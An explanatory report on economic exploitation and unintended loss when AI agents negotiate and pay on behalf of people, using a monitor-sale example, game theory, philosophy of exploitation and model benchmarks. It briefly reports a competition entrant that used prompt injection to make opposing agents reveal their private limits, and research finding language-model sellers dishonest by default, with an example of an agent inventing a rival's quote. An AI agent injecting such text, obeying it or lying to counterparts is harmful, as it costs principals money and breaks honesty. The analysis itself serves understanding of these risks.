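# Economic exploitation and unintended loss when AI agents trade with each other

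## How one AI agent makes a deal with another

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as opening web pages, writing messages, filling in forms and, if someone has given it the means, making payments. People and firms now use agents for some of their buying and selling. An agent's *principal* is the person or firm it acts for, who gains or loses from its deals. Its *mandate* is what the principal has told it to seek, allowed it to do and forbidden it to do. If the other party also uses an agent, that agent is the *counterpart*.

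*A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (2026) distinguishes agentic shopping, in which software finds, compares and recommends products, from agentic commerce, in which software also alters the checkout, pays and handles what follows the purchase. A bad recommendation mostly wastes its reader's time, but when an agent can accept terms and move money, its principal bears the losses from its mistakes, and a clever counterpart can gain by exploiting it.

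### A monitor, $60 and $100

A dealer won't sell a refurbished computer monitor for less than $60, because another shop has offered that much. A student would pay up to $100. A seller's *reservation price* is the least they would accept, and a buyer's is the most they would pay. The $40 gap between the two is the *surplus*. At a price of $80, each gains $20, because the student pays $20 less than the monitor is worth to them and the dealer gets $20 more than the other shop offered. At $95, the student gains $5 and the dealer $35. Any price between $60 and $100 divides the same $40, and if the two never agree, neither gains anything.

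If the dealer had wanted at least $110, no price would have suited both sides. Negotiation textbooks call the range of prices that both would accept the zone of possible agreement. When that zone is empty, both agents should end the negotiation.

Real contracts have more in them than a price, and the other terms can change how much there is to divide. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *From Chats to Markets*, built a set of 160 negotiation tasks around this point. Stripped down to a single extra term, their model gives the buyer and the seller these gains:

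- buyer: U_b = V − p + b
- seller: U_s = p − C + s

Here V is the buyer's reservation price for the bare product, C is the seller's, p is the price, and b and s are what the extra term is worth to the buyer and the seller (negative if it is a cost). Adding the two lines cancels p and leaves a total surplus of V − C + b + s. Haggling over the price therefore only changes how the surplus is divided, while an extra term increases it if b + s is positive. Suppose delivery by Friday is worth $15 to the student and costs the dealer $5. The surplus rises from $40 to $50, and at a price of $90 with delivery each side gains $25, up from $20.

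Language models are fairly poor at finding such trades. The agents that Liu and colleagues tested usually reached an agreement, but the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored only 42.3 out of 100 on a scale that rewards large joint gains. Average scores fell by 5.7 points when the market grew from one buyer and one seller to several. These models date from earlier in 2026 and newer ones have replaced them, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

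### One purchase from start to finish

The student asks an agent to find a 27-inch monitor in good condition, for no more than $100 in total, delivered by Friday. The agent knows only what is in this request and what it has kept from earlier conversations. It doesn't know that the student's laptop has only one kind of port, and it may not ask. Visa sent 22 personal shopping agents on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper's preferences or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. Nobody has committed to anything yet, so a misunderstanding is easier to fix now than at any later step.

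The agent next searches the part of the market it can access. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) sent programs that openly identified themselves as automated to 555 merchant sites. The programs could not read even the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and the share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. An agent can't consider a cheaper offer on a page it can't read. Searching commits nobody to a deal, and reporting that nothing suitable exists is sometimes the correct result. In some tasks in *Agentic Commerce World* (2026), a test environment for buying and selling agents, an agent passes by finding no match and abstaining.

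If the price isn't fixed, the agents negotiate. In the protocol of Liu and colleagues, they take turns sending messages, each of which pairs ordinary prose with a structured contract that lists the price and other terms. They have a deal once both have proposed identical contracts. Each agent can see its own limit, the public description of the product and the messages so far, but it has to guess the other side's limit. An agent can usually withdraw an offer that the other side hasn't accepted, but it can't take back information it has revealed. Once the student's agent has written that it could go up to $100, the dealer's agent has little reason to settle for $80.

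The technical standards for agent purchases give little help with negotiation. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol standardize catalogues and checkout, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user authorized. *Agentic Commerce World* compares these standards with its own list of tasks. It finds no direct equivalent in any of them for leaving a negotiation in which no price suits both sides. It finds a partial equivalent for a negotiating deadline in the expiry date on an AP2 authorization.

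Once one agent accepts, the deal can be cancelled only as the seller's terms and the law allow. The buyer's agent has to decide based on what the seller has published or told it, which may not be enough. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe an agent that has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The rate page lists a nightly price and says it includes a mandatory charge, but doesn't give the tax, so the agent can't tell whether the stay fits the budget. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues assessed 330 online merchants and found that the full total could be determined at only 18. A page that leaves out tax can still be lawful. Since May 2025, a US federal rule has required sellers of short-term lodging and event tickets to show a total price, but it lets them leave out government charges until shortly before the customer consents.

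A human shopper would wait until the till to find out the tax, but an agent with a hard spending limit must refuse, ask for the amount or risk exceeding the limit. Sometimes a different term settles the matter. At the same resort, the cancellation rule was worded precisely enough for the agent to decline without knowing the total.

Payment follows, and how final it is depends on the method. A cardholder can dispute a charge. With x402, a protocol through which software pays for online services in stablecoins (digital tokens pegged to the dollar), the steps run as follows:

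1. The agent requests a resource, such as a page of market data.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the authorization and records the transfer on a blockchain.

No person approves the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer, as Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, points out. Nor can the payer reverse a settled transfer. The money comes back only if the recipient sends it. Signed payment mandates and spending limits can cap the damage in advance. (An AP2 "mandate" is a signed record of an authorization, which is narrower than the sense of the word used here.)

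No one knows whether the monitor works until it arrives. The student can then return it, if the terms allow, or open a dispute, and the outcome of a dispute may depend on what the agent saw before it accepted. In the resort case, the only record of the displayed terms was the agent's own. The protocols' signatures prove what was in the cart, but not that it matched the request. These problems hardly arise when an agent buys a data lookup, because the answer comes back in the same exchange and there is nothing to return.

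*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which analyses markets where agents trade with one another, argues that real-time human oversight will often be impossible because such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant. In those cases, limits on an agent have to be set before it starts.

### Three kinds of harm

Suppose the monitor sells for $97. The student gets $3 of the $40 and the dealer gets $37. No value is wasted, and the student is still slightly better off than without the monitor, so any complaint is about the split. Whether that complaint is justified depends on what share is considered fair, since $3 is well below a benchmark of $20 but above a benchmark of zero.

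Agents can also reduce the total gain, however it is shared. The student's agent might misread its limit, refuse to go above $55 and walk away, losing the whole $40. Or the agents might make a deal that should never have happened. Suppose the monitor flickers and is worth only $30 to the student. At $80, the student loses $50 and the dealer gains $20, which leaves the pair $30 worse off than if the other shop had bought it for $60. An agent might also exceed its mandate and pay $115 for a monitor that works perfectly. The dealer then gains $55 and the student loses $15, but the total is still $40. A positive total therefore doesn't show that a deal was good for both principals.

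Agents can also do well for their own principals while harming other people. A second dealer might sell an identical monitor with the same $60 limit. If the two dealers' agents undercut each other, the student pays little more than $60. If both hold out for $95 and each gets half of the customers, a dealer can expect about $17.50 per customer, where competition would have left it almost nothing. The student then pays nearly $35 more, and a poorer student who would have paid $80 buys no monitor, which destroys $20 of surplus that no dealer collects. Neither dealer has any reason to complain about its agent, so the harm is hard to notice from inside either firm.

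### Where agents trade in 2026

Shopping agents handle very little of the money, though they get most of the attention. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same weekend a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds, two thousand times as much.

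Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the fraud-prevention company's own network of merchants, counts 197 times as many agent orders as in the 2025 peak season. The total can still be small, because there were almost no agent orders in 2025. The average agent order came to $218, against $98 for purchases people made directly. More than half of the agent orders in the week to 29 November came from Muse, an assistant that Meta had introduced only in September. Although 54% of US adults have used AI for some shopping task, Wahba reports that only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

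Counts of agent payments deserve more suspicion. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on the Base blockchain by the third quarter of 2026, over 87% of them for less than ten cents. Typically, a developer puts money in an agent's wallet, and the agent spends it on data, computing power or the help of a more capable model without asking about each purchase.

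But Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million such payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days. They found that in 21% of the payments the money went from a wallet to itself or round a closed loop, and in another 64% it stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Independent demand accounted for between $188,000 and $20.3 million. Because facilitators cover the network fees, anyone can inflate the number of payments almost for free.

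Hodge, writing for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, screened payments on three blockchains and estimated that agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million in likely commerce since May 2025, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The test counts a wallet as an ordinary script if it keeps paying one service the same price, so it may miss some real agents, but even double the estimate would be small, at most about $3.8 million.

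Corporate procurement involves larger sums. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators for supplier contracts with binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Vladimir Keil, whose start-up Lio sells procurement agents, described smaller purchases in an October 2026 podcast, which 鲍 wrote up for a Chinese financial news site in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Keil said large companies have never haggled over purchases below $50,000 because they lack the staff, and that Lio's agents now do it for them. According to him, a person at first approves the agent's proposal in every round, but as trust grows customers let it negotiate alone, in some cases up to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

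Keil also argued that even a mediocre negotiating agent carries almost no risk, since the alternative was no negotiation at all. That is true if the agent can only lower an invoice the company would have paid anyway. But an agent that can also change quantities, delivery dates or warranties could agree to a worse deal than the original invoice.

### An agent on the other side, or a person

In most of this trade, only one side has an agent that bargains. Four fifths of the agent orders that Forter recorded in the last full week of November went through a store's ordinary web pages, where the agent clicked and filled in forms as a shopper would and paid the price the store had set. An x402 server sets a price that the agent can accept or refuse. Lio's software may well be writing to a supplier's sales staff rather than to another agent. Cases with a bargaining agent on each side come mostly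 from experiments such as Anthropic's Project Deal, in which agents traded with each other on behalf of the company's employees.

The difference matters because some tactics work on one kind of opponent and fail on the other. The largest test so far is a competition led by Jared Curhan and Michelle Vaccaro of MIT, with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. Some of its findings would be familiar to human negotiators. Agents designed to be warm did better than ruthless ones, and opposing agents routinely walked away from one that was instructed to care only about winning. PYMNTS describes another entrant that did well by using prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. The injected text made opponents reveal their private negotiating positions. This method has no human parallel, because a salesperson wouldn't obey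 a message ordering them to state their lowest price. If the dealer's agent obeys one, the student's agent learns about the $60 and can offer $61.

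## What counts as exploitation and what counts as unintended loss

If the dealer's agent reveals its $60 limit and then sells the monitor for $61, the dealer still makes a dollar. Whether the student's agent has exploited the dealer depends on what "exploit" means, and game theorists, decision theorists and moral philosophers each use the word differently. There are also many deals in which someone loses money without being exploited, because the other side only accepted what was offered.

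### What an opponent could win

In game theory, *exploitability* is the most that an opponent can gain from a player's strategy by choosing the best reply to it, beyond what the opponent would get against sound play. For two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives a definition that amounts to this:

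exploitability(σ) = max over σ′ of u(σ′, σ) − v*

Here σ is the player's strategy, and u(σ′, σ) is what the opponent earns on average by replying with σ′. The value v* is what the opponent earns in a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

In rock-paper-scissors at $1 a round, sound play means choosing each move a third of the time, and v* is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of $0.25 a round. Always playing rock would earn nothing, and always playing scissors would lose $0.25 a round. Paper is therefore the best reply, and the player's exploitability is $0.25 a round, or about $250 over a thousand rounds.

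This is a worst case that the player may never meet. Against someone who always plays scissors, the same habit makes money. The measure is also crude in games that end in a win or a loss. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that a strong chess program with one beatable line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They instead trained an opponent against one fixed program to see how hard it was to learn to beat that program. In Leduc, a small poker game, a near-perfect player won 0.72 units a game against a weak program, while an opponent trained against that program won about 2.2. A seller who knows which model a shopper uses, and can practise on a copy, is in the same position as the trained opponent.

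Bargaining doesn't fit the formula because it isn't zero-sum (both sides lose if they fail to agree) and has no single v* to subtract. Paying $95 is the student's best reply to a dealer who clearly won't go lower, and accepting $65 is the dealer's best reply to a student who clearly won't go higher, so both prices are equilibria. We therefore have to choose a benchmark deal to measure a loss. A student who pays $95 does $15 worse than with an even split and about $35 worse than if two dealers competed, but $5 better than with no deal.

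Sensible benchmarks can differ even on which deal is best. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that can be read as two firms choosing a shared technical standard. Under standard B the firms gain 4 and 1. Under standard S they gain 2 each, and if they choose differently they gain nothing. B gives the larger total, while S gives the worse-off firm more. John Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the two gains, favours tossing a coin between the standards, because the expected gains are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 under either standard. However, no impartial rule would support a firm that demanded a deal giving it 11 and the other firm 1 over a deal giving it 10 and the other firm 15.

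Stastny and colleagues also built agents that could switch between fairness rules, and these cooperated more often. But this flexibility lets a counterpart hold out for whichever rule favors it.

### Paying to end up where you started

One kind of loss can be identified without a benchmark. Suppose an agent has monitor A. It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. A counterpart offers C in return for A and $1, then B for C and $1, then A for B and $1. The agent accepts each offer and ends up with monitor A again and $3 less. The counterpart can then repeat the cycle. Decision theorists call this a *money pump*. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

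An agent that looks ahead can escape this version. It foresees that if it traded C for B, it would then pay to get A back, ending with A after paying $3 in total, so it prefers to keep C. Knowing that it will stop at C, it makes only the first swap and pays $1 for something it wanted more than A.

But a cleverer counterpart can use the agent's foresight against it. It might say: "Pay me $1 now and keep A, and we're done. If you refuse, I'll offer you B for A. If you refuse that too, I'll offer you C for A." The agent reasons backwards. It would accept C at the last step, so at the step before it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. Its choice now is therefore between B and A with $1 less, and it prefers A with $1 less. It pays $1 to keep what it could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and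 Rabinowicz, 2020) develops a pump of this kind to avoid a weakness in earlier ones, which had to assume that the agent would still trust itself to act rationally even after acting irrationally.

The other reply is *resolute choice*, in which the agent decides at the start to refuse every swap and sticks to that plan. Gustafsson objects that at the last step the agent still prefers C to A, so sticking to the plan means choosing against its preference. If making the plan changed the preference, then the original preference was at fault, which is the argument's conclusion. That may be right about rationality, but the student mainly wants to keep the $3. A rule in the payment software that forbids paying twice for the same item would stop the three-swap pump, whether or not the agent is rational.

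Language models sometimes have circular preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, repeatedly asked seven open-weight models to choose between pairs of items and found cycles that random variation could not explain. Asked whom a runaway car should hit, one model chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves like a committee voting by majority, which can produce cycles even when each member has a consistent ranking. Cycles may be rarer in choices about money. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models menus of financial assets and found almost no cycles. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found fewer cycles in larger models.

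Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option on the menu, or adding a clearly worse third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one asset to another. This mattered only when the choice was close. A seller who controls the menu probably can't run a money pump on such an agent, but may be able to sway close choices in its own favor.

An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can also be exploited through a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked fifteen models how likely a share's next daily return was to fall in various ranges. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a small fall, 0.3833 for a small rise, and 0.8167 for "one or the other", though the first two add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought the two separate bets at the model's odds and sold it the combined one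 would make a certain profit of 0.0334. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for the most consistent model to 0.2 for the least consistent. Nobody could trade at these odds, so the figures measure inconsistency, not losses. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make the inconsistency ten times worse, which matters in a negotiation because the counterpart writes much of what the agent reads.

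An agent with consistent preferences can still lose money to other traders. Harris's *Summary*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher Adam Bales, gives the example of someone who can take your money because they know the stock market better than you do.

### Taking unfair advantage

Most moral philosophers define exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) notes that they have focused mostly on deals that benefit both sides, since fraud and coercion already explain what is wrong with many of the deals that don't. The standard example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is much better off, but the seller seems to have done something wrong.

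An unequal split of the surplus can't be what makes the sale to the hiker wrong. If the hiker values their life at $1 million, they get 99.9% of the surplus, so by that test the hiker would be exploiting the seller.

Alan Wertheimer proposed a different test, in which the fair price is the one that a hypothetical competitive market would produce if neither side lacked information or was under undue pressure. This test explains the water case, but it has an odd consequence for the monitor. If many dealers could supply one for $60, the fair price is about $60, so an even split at $80 favours the dealer.

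Critics doubt both of Wertheimer's conditions. Information costs money to acquire, and a dealer who has learned to tell good screens from bad may reasonably charge for that knowledge. Pressure can also be innocent. Someone who has forgotten their lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and the seller has done them no wrong. According to Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Ruth Sample finds the market test too conservative.

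Philosophers also disagree about whether it matters how the weakness arose. A tourist who has lost everything but a phone to a burglar, for example, might have to sell it today to the only buyer around. With more time the phone might fetch $1,000, but now the tourist would accept as little as $100. Nash's rule uses $100 as the tourist's reservation price, regardless of why it is so low. Hillel Steiner thinks such a deal is exploitative because of the earlier injustice, while Robert Goodin thinks the source of the weakness makes no difference.

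An AI agent has no money of its own, so when a counterpart takes advantage of its weakness, the loss falls on the agent's principal, who is the one wronged. It is harder to identify the exploiter. Benjamin Ferguson holds that people exploit someone only if they gain unfairly and believe, or ought to have believed, that their gain wrongs the other party. A person who plants a prompt injection clearly meets this test. But suppose a firm's pricing agent has learned by trial and error that certain shopping agents accept anything labelled "final offer", and nobody at the firm knows. Whether they ought to have believed that the gain wrongs the shoppers depends on how easily they could have found out. If they couldn't have, then on Ferguson's account nobody has exploited the shoppers, even though the firm has made a large unfair gain.

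For trade between agents, a definition of exploitation works better if it leaves out states of mind and blame is treated separately. *Exploitation* then means gaining from a counterpart's weakness in a way that leaves the counterpart's principal worse off than a stated fair benchmark. If that benchmark is an even split, the $61 sale exploits the dealer, who gets $19 less because its agent obeyed an order it should have ignored. The dealer loses almost nothing when the sale is compared with the price that competing dealers would reach, although the trick was just as dishonest.

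### Losses that nobody intended

An *unintended loss* is a loss from a deal that the principal would have refused if it had known what the agent could have known. The principal has a loss if it is worse off than it would have been without the deal. What the agent could have known includes anything it could have read, asked or worked out before accepting, at a cost in proportion to the purchase. For example, an agent buying a $100 monitor isn't expected to commission a laboratory test.

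If the seller's listing mentioned the flicker and the student's agent didn't read that far, the $50 loss on the monitor is a clear case of unintended loss rather than exploitation, because the seller disclosed the fault.

Now suppose the monitor passed every test, but one in fifty monitors of that model fails within a month and the seller gives no refunds. If a working monitor is worth $100 and a failed one is worth nothing, the monitor is worth $98 on average, so $80 is a good price. If the student's monitor fails, the student has lost $80 through bad luck.

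If the agent pays $80 for a monitor that a shop it never searched sells for $65, the student forgoes a gain of $15 but is still $20 better off than with no monitor. If the agent already had the $65 offer when it paid $80, the student has lost $15, because the agent would otherwise have bought the monitor for $65. The student also forgoes a gain when the agent walks away from a good deal.

Some losses come from risks the principal accepted. The student might tell the agent that an untested monitor is fine if it's cheap. If one in five is dead, the average value is $80, so $50 is a reasonable bet. If the monitor turns out to be dead, the student has lost a gamble they chose to take.

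Mandates seldom specify how much risk to take, so the agent decides. Buchanan and Foster gave their twelve models no instruction about risk. All of them avoided it, but to different degrees, so different models chose different portfolios from the same menu. An agent's willingness to take a bet is therefore poor evidence that its principal would have taken it. When the mandate doesn't cover risk, the test is whether the principal would have accepted the odds. A student with only $50 left for the term probably would not have.

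Exploitation and unintended loss can occur together. For example, a dealer might disclose the flicker only on the ninth page of a listing because shopping agents tend to stop reading at the third. Exploitation can also occur without unintended loss. If a fraudulent listing is so convincing that no agent could reasonably have seen through it, the seller has exploited the student, but the loss is not unintended in this sense because the student's agent missed nothing it could have known.

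### Four hard cases

*A better bargainer.* The dealer's agent doesn't lie or hide anything, but it is more patient and argues better, and the price ends up at $95. The student is $15 worse off than with an even split because the student's agent is weaker, so the definition applies. But it also applies to nearly every negotiation, since one side is nearly always better at bargaining, and people don't usually blame a chess player for using an opponent's mistake. Ferguson raises the same worry about theories of exploitation in general. If almost every deal counts as exploitation, the word no longer identifies deals that are objectionable.

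A better benchmark is the range of prices that competent agents usually reach with this dealer. If they often pay $95, the student did badly but was not exploited. A more serious complaint is that the same people may lose every time. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses the term in its title to mean disparities in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and from differences in their quality and number. Early tests do show weaker agents losing predictably to stronger ones, though *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether this is more troubling than the inequalities people already live with. This complaint is about how good agents are distributed, and it can hold even if each deal was fair on its own.

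*An honest high price.* A dealer asks $97 for a monitor that other shops sell for $70, and the student's agent accepts without looking elsewhere. There is no unintended loss, because the student is still $3 better off than without a monitor, despite missing a further gain of $27. Whether the dealer exploited the student depends on who else is quoted that price. John Locke thought a merchant could charge a hungry town the high price that famine had produced there, but could not charge one captain in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor. By that standard, a dealer who quotes everyone $97 has merely set a bad price, but one whose software recognizes a careless agent and quotes $97 only to that agent is exploiting the student. A human shopkeeper can seldom judge each customer so precisely, but a pricing agent could do it with every request it receives.

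*A false claim about a rival's quote.* The student's agent falsely says that another shop has offered the monitor for $65. The dealer, who would have settled at $80, sells for $66. This time the dealer is the victim, and the benchmark is easy to set. It is the price the two would have reached without the lie, and the dealer got $14 less. The dealer still makes $6, so it has no unintended loss, but under almost any account of exploitation, the student's side exploited it. If the dealer would have sold for $66 anyway, the lie was an attempt at exploitation that gained nothing. Agents do tell such lies. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) found that language-model sellers were dishonest by default.

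A sound trade can turn out badly. A café's agent agrees to buy 1,000 pounds of coffee over the year at $5 a pound, when good forecasts put the average market price at $5.20. The market price then falls to $4, and the café pays $1,000 more than it would have without the contract. The deal was good given what the agent could have known when it signed, so this is bad luck rather than an unintended loss. The café may even have accepted the risk, if it wanted a fixed price. But if the agent had relied on last year's forecast when the current one was $4.10, the loss would be unintended, because the café would have refused the contract.

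### The argument that both agents agreed

There is a simple argument that none of this can be exploitation:

1. Both agents agreed to the deal.
2. When an agent agrees, its principal consents.
3. People consent only to deals that make them better off.
4. A deal that both sides consent to, and gain from, wrongs neither of them.
5. So the deal exploits no one.

The agents have usually agreed to the trade, except in cases of prompt injection. If text planted by the counterpart leads an agent to send "accept", the agent has carried out the counterpart's order, and it is a stretch to call that agreement. A lie undermines agreement less, because the deceived agent still weighed the offer, though on false information.

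Treating the agent's agreement as the principal's consent is more doubtful. A student who set a limit of $100 has not consented to pay $115. Within the limit, the student has agreed to let the agent use its judgment, but not to accept whatever a counterpart can trick it into. A defender of treating agreement as consent can answer that people who send out a careless agent accept the consequences, and that if sellers had to protect them, nobody would bother to choose a careful one. This moral hazard argument is fair against a principal who knew the agent's faults, but much weaker against one who had no way to test the agent.

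The weakest claim is that people consent only to what benefits them. Even for human shoppers, it holds only if they know what they are buying. For agents, it also requires that the agent's choices follow the principal's interests and be consistent with each other. The agent that skipped the note about the flicker agreed to its trade, and the agent in the money pump agrees to all three swaps and would agree to three more.

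Philosophers dispute the premise that a deal wrongs no one if both sides consent and gain. Its defenders appeal to the *non-worseness claim*, which holds that if a seller has every right not to sell, then selling can't be worse than not selling, as long as the buyer benefits and consents and no outsider is harmed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation are sceptical because the claim would also excuse anyone who sells generators at inflated prices after a disaster. One can also accept the claim but conclude that not selling generators when people need them may be worse than it seemed.

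Even if such a deal does wrong the buyer, a ban may not help. If the seller can't charge $1,000 for the bottle of water, they might sell it for $5, or they might not come to the desert. A ban works best when the seller has no competitors and would still make money at a fair price. In a highly competitive market, the seller can't afford to offer better terms.

For the student, "no deal" is often the wrong comparison. Usually the dealer who charged $97 for the monitor would have taken $80, or another shop had a similar one for less, and the student's agent failed to get either. Where either alternative existed, the $3 gain is a weak defence of the price.

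The argument does not apply to the two dealers who both hold out for $95, because the non-worseness claim covers only deals that harm no outsider. The high price shuts out the poorer student, who never agreed to anything.

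## Unequal bargaining skill and who gets the gains

Any price between $60 and $100 would suit both the student and the dealer, so their limits alone don't determine the price they will agree on. In a bargaining model the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, the price depends on how much each side loses by waiting. The model divides the gains unequally even when neither side lies or makes a mistake.

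### Patience and the first offer

In Rubinstein's model, two parties take turns proposing how to split a sum of money until one of them accepts. The longer they take to agree, the less the money is worth to both of them. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) explains that each party has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience. To a party with a discount factor of 0.9, $10 in the next round is worth $9 now.

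Suppose the dealer proposes first. The student will accept any offer that is at least as good as refusing and proposing a split in the next round, so the dealer offers exactly that much. Let x be the share the dealer keeps when the dealer proposes, and y the share the student keeps when the student proposes. With d1 for the dealer's patience and d2 for the student's, two conditions must hold:

- 1 − x = d2·y (the student is just willing to accept)
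- 1 − y = d1·x (the dealer is just willing to accept)

Solving them for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2) / (1 − d1·d2)

If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the dealer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53 of the $40 surplus, and the monitor sells for about $81. If the student's factor is 0.8, the dealer gets 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71, and the price rises to $88.57. If the dealer's factor is 0.8 and the student's is 0.9, the dealer gets 0.36 and the price is $74.29, even though the dealer still makes the first offer. The student accepts the opening offer in all three cases, but the price depends on how much each side would lose by waiting.

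If there is time for only one offer, the proposer can ask for almost everything, because the other side gets nothing by refusing. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in bargaining games of different lengths. When both sides knew each other's limits and only one offer was possible, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus if they made the offer and 0.4% if they received it. With six messages, the shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also split the surplus more evenly in longer games, but Grok 4.7 sellers still got 98.7% when they started and 17.4% when they didn't.

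### What an agent has in place of patience

Two agents can finish ten rounds of bargaining in a minute, so their principals usually lose almost nothing by waiting. In Rubinstein's model, two parties with discount factors of 0.99 would split the surplus 50.3% to 49.7%. Language models often split it much less evenly. Their apparent patience is mostly a habit of conceding early or late, which comes from training or the prompt.

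Deng and colleagues showed that a prompt can change how patiently an agent bargains. They had copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a long-outdated Google model, bargain with each other, and inferred each agent's discount factor, a measure of its patience, from the final prices. When they told an agent that it was busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price, its estimated discount factor fell. A student who tells an agent to "get this sorted quickly" may only mean "don't bother me with questions", but the agent could take it as a reason to concede.

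The opening offer matters too. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models bargain against copies of themselves and found that the first price closely predicted the last one, with a correlation of about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that the models opened at extreme prices whether their position was strong or weak, while people adapted. An agent that does this may waste a real advantage its principal has, such as a written quote from another shop.

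*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of model is worth to a trader. The Yale-led study simulated 15,000 negotiations in which each of five models from 2025 played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 listings from Craigslist and Amazon, 400 of which had room for a deal. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Every model got the same prompt, which included expert advice on negotiating.

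| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share as seller | List price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | $2.00 / $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | $1.25 / $10.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | $0.27 / $1.10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | $2.00 / $8.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | $0.30 / $2.50 |

These are averages over all opponents, and individual pairings varied more. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6% of the surplus when it bought from o3, while o3 kept 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3. For the student, those shares would mean paying about $95 and about $75, respectively, for the same monitor.

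o3 bargained hard and still completed the most deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times its own limit, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then it came down quickly. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, giving up about two thirds of its remaining room in each round, yet it closed the fewest deals, 86.4% against 98.0% for o3. Bergemann and colleagues didn't vary these behaviors one at a time, so their results can't show how much of o3's success came from its high opening price.

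When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold below its own limit in 11.5% of the 200 listings with no room for a deal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. A principal whose agent does this loses money, which is worse than getting a small share of a gain.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office, each for under ten minutes, about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each employee had a $100 budget. For a week, their agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and nobody could step in or approve a deal.

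Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which copy was real, until they had answered a survey on all four. In the real market, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

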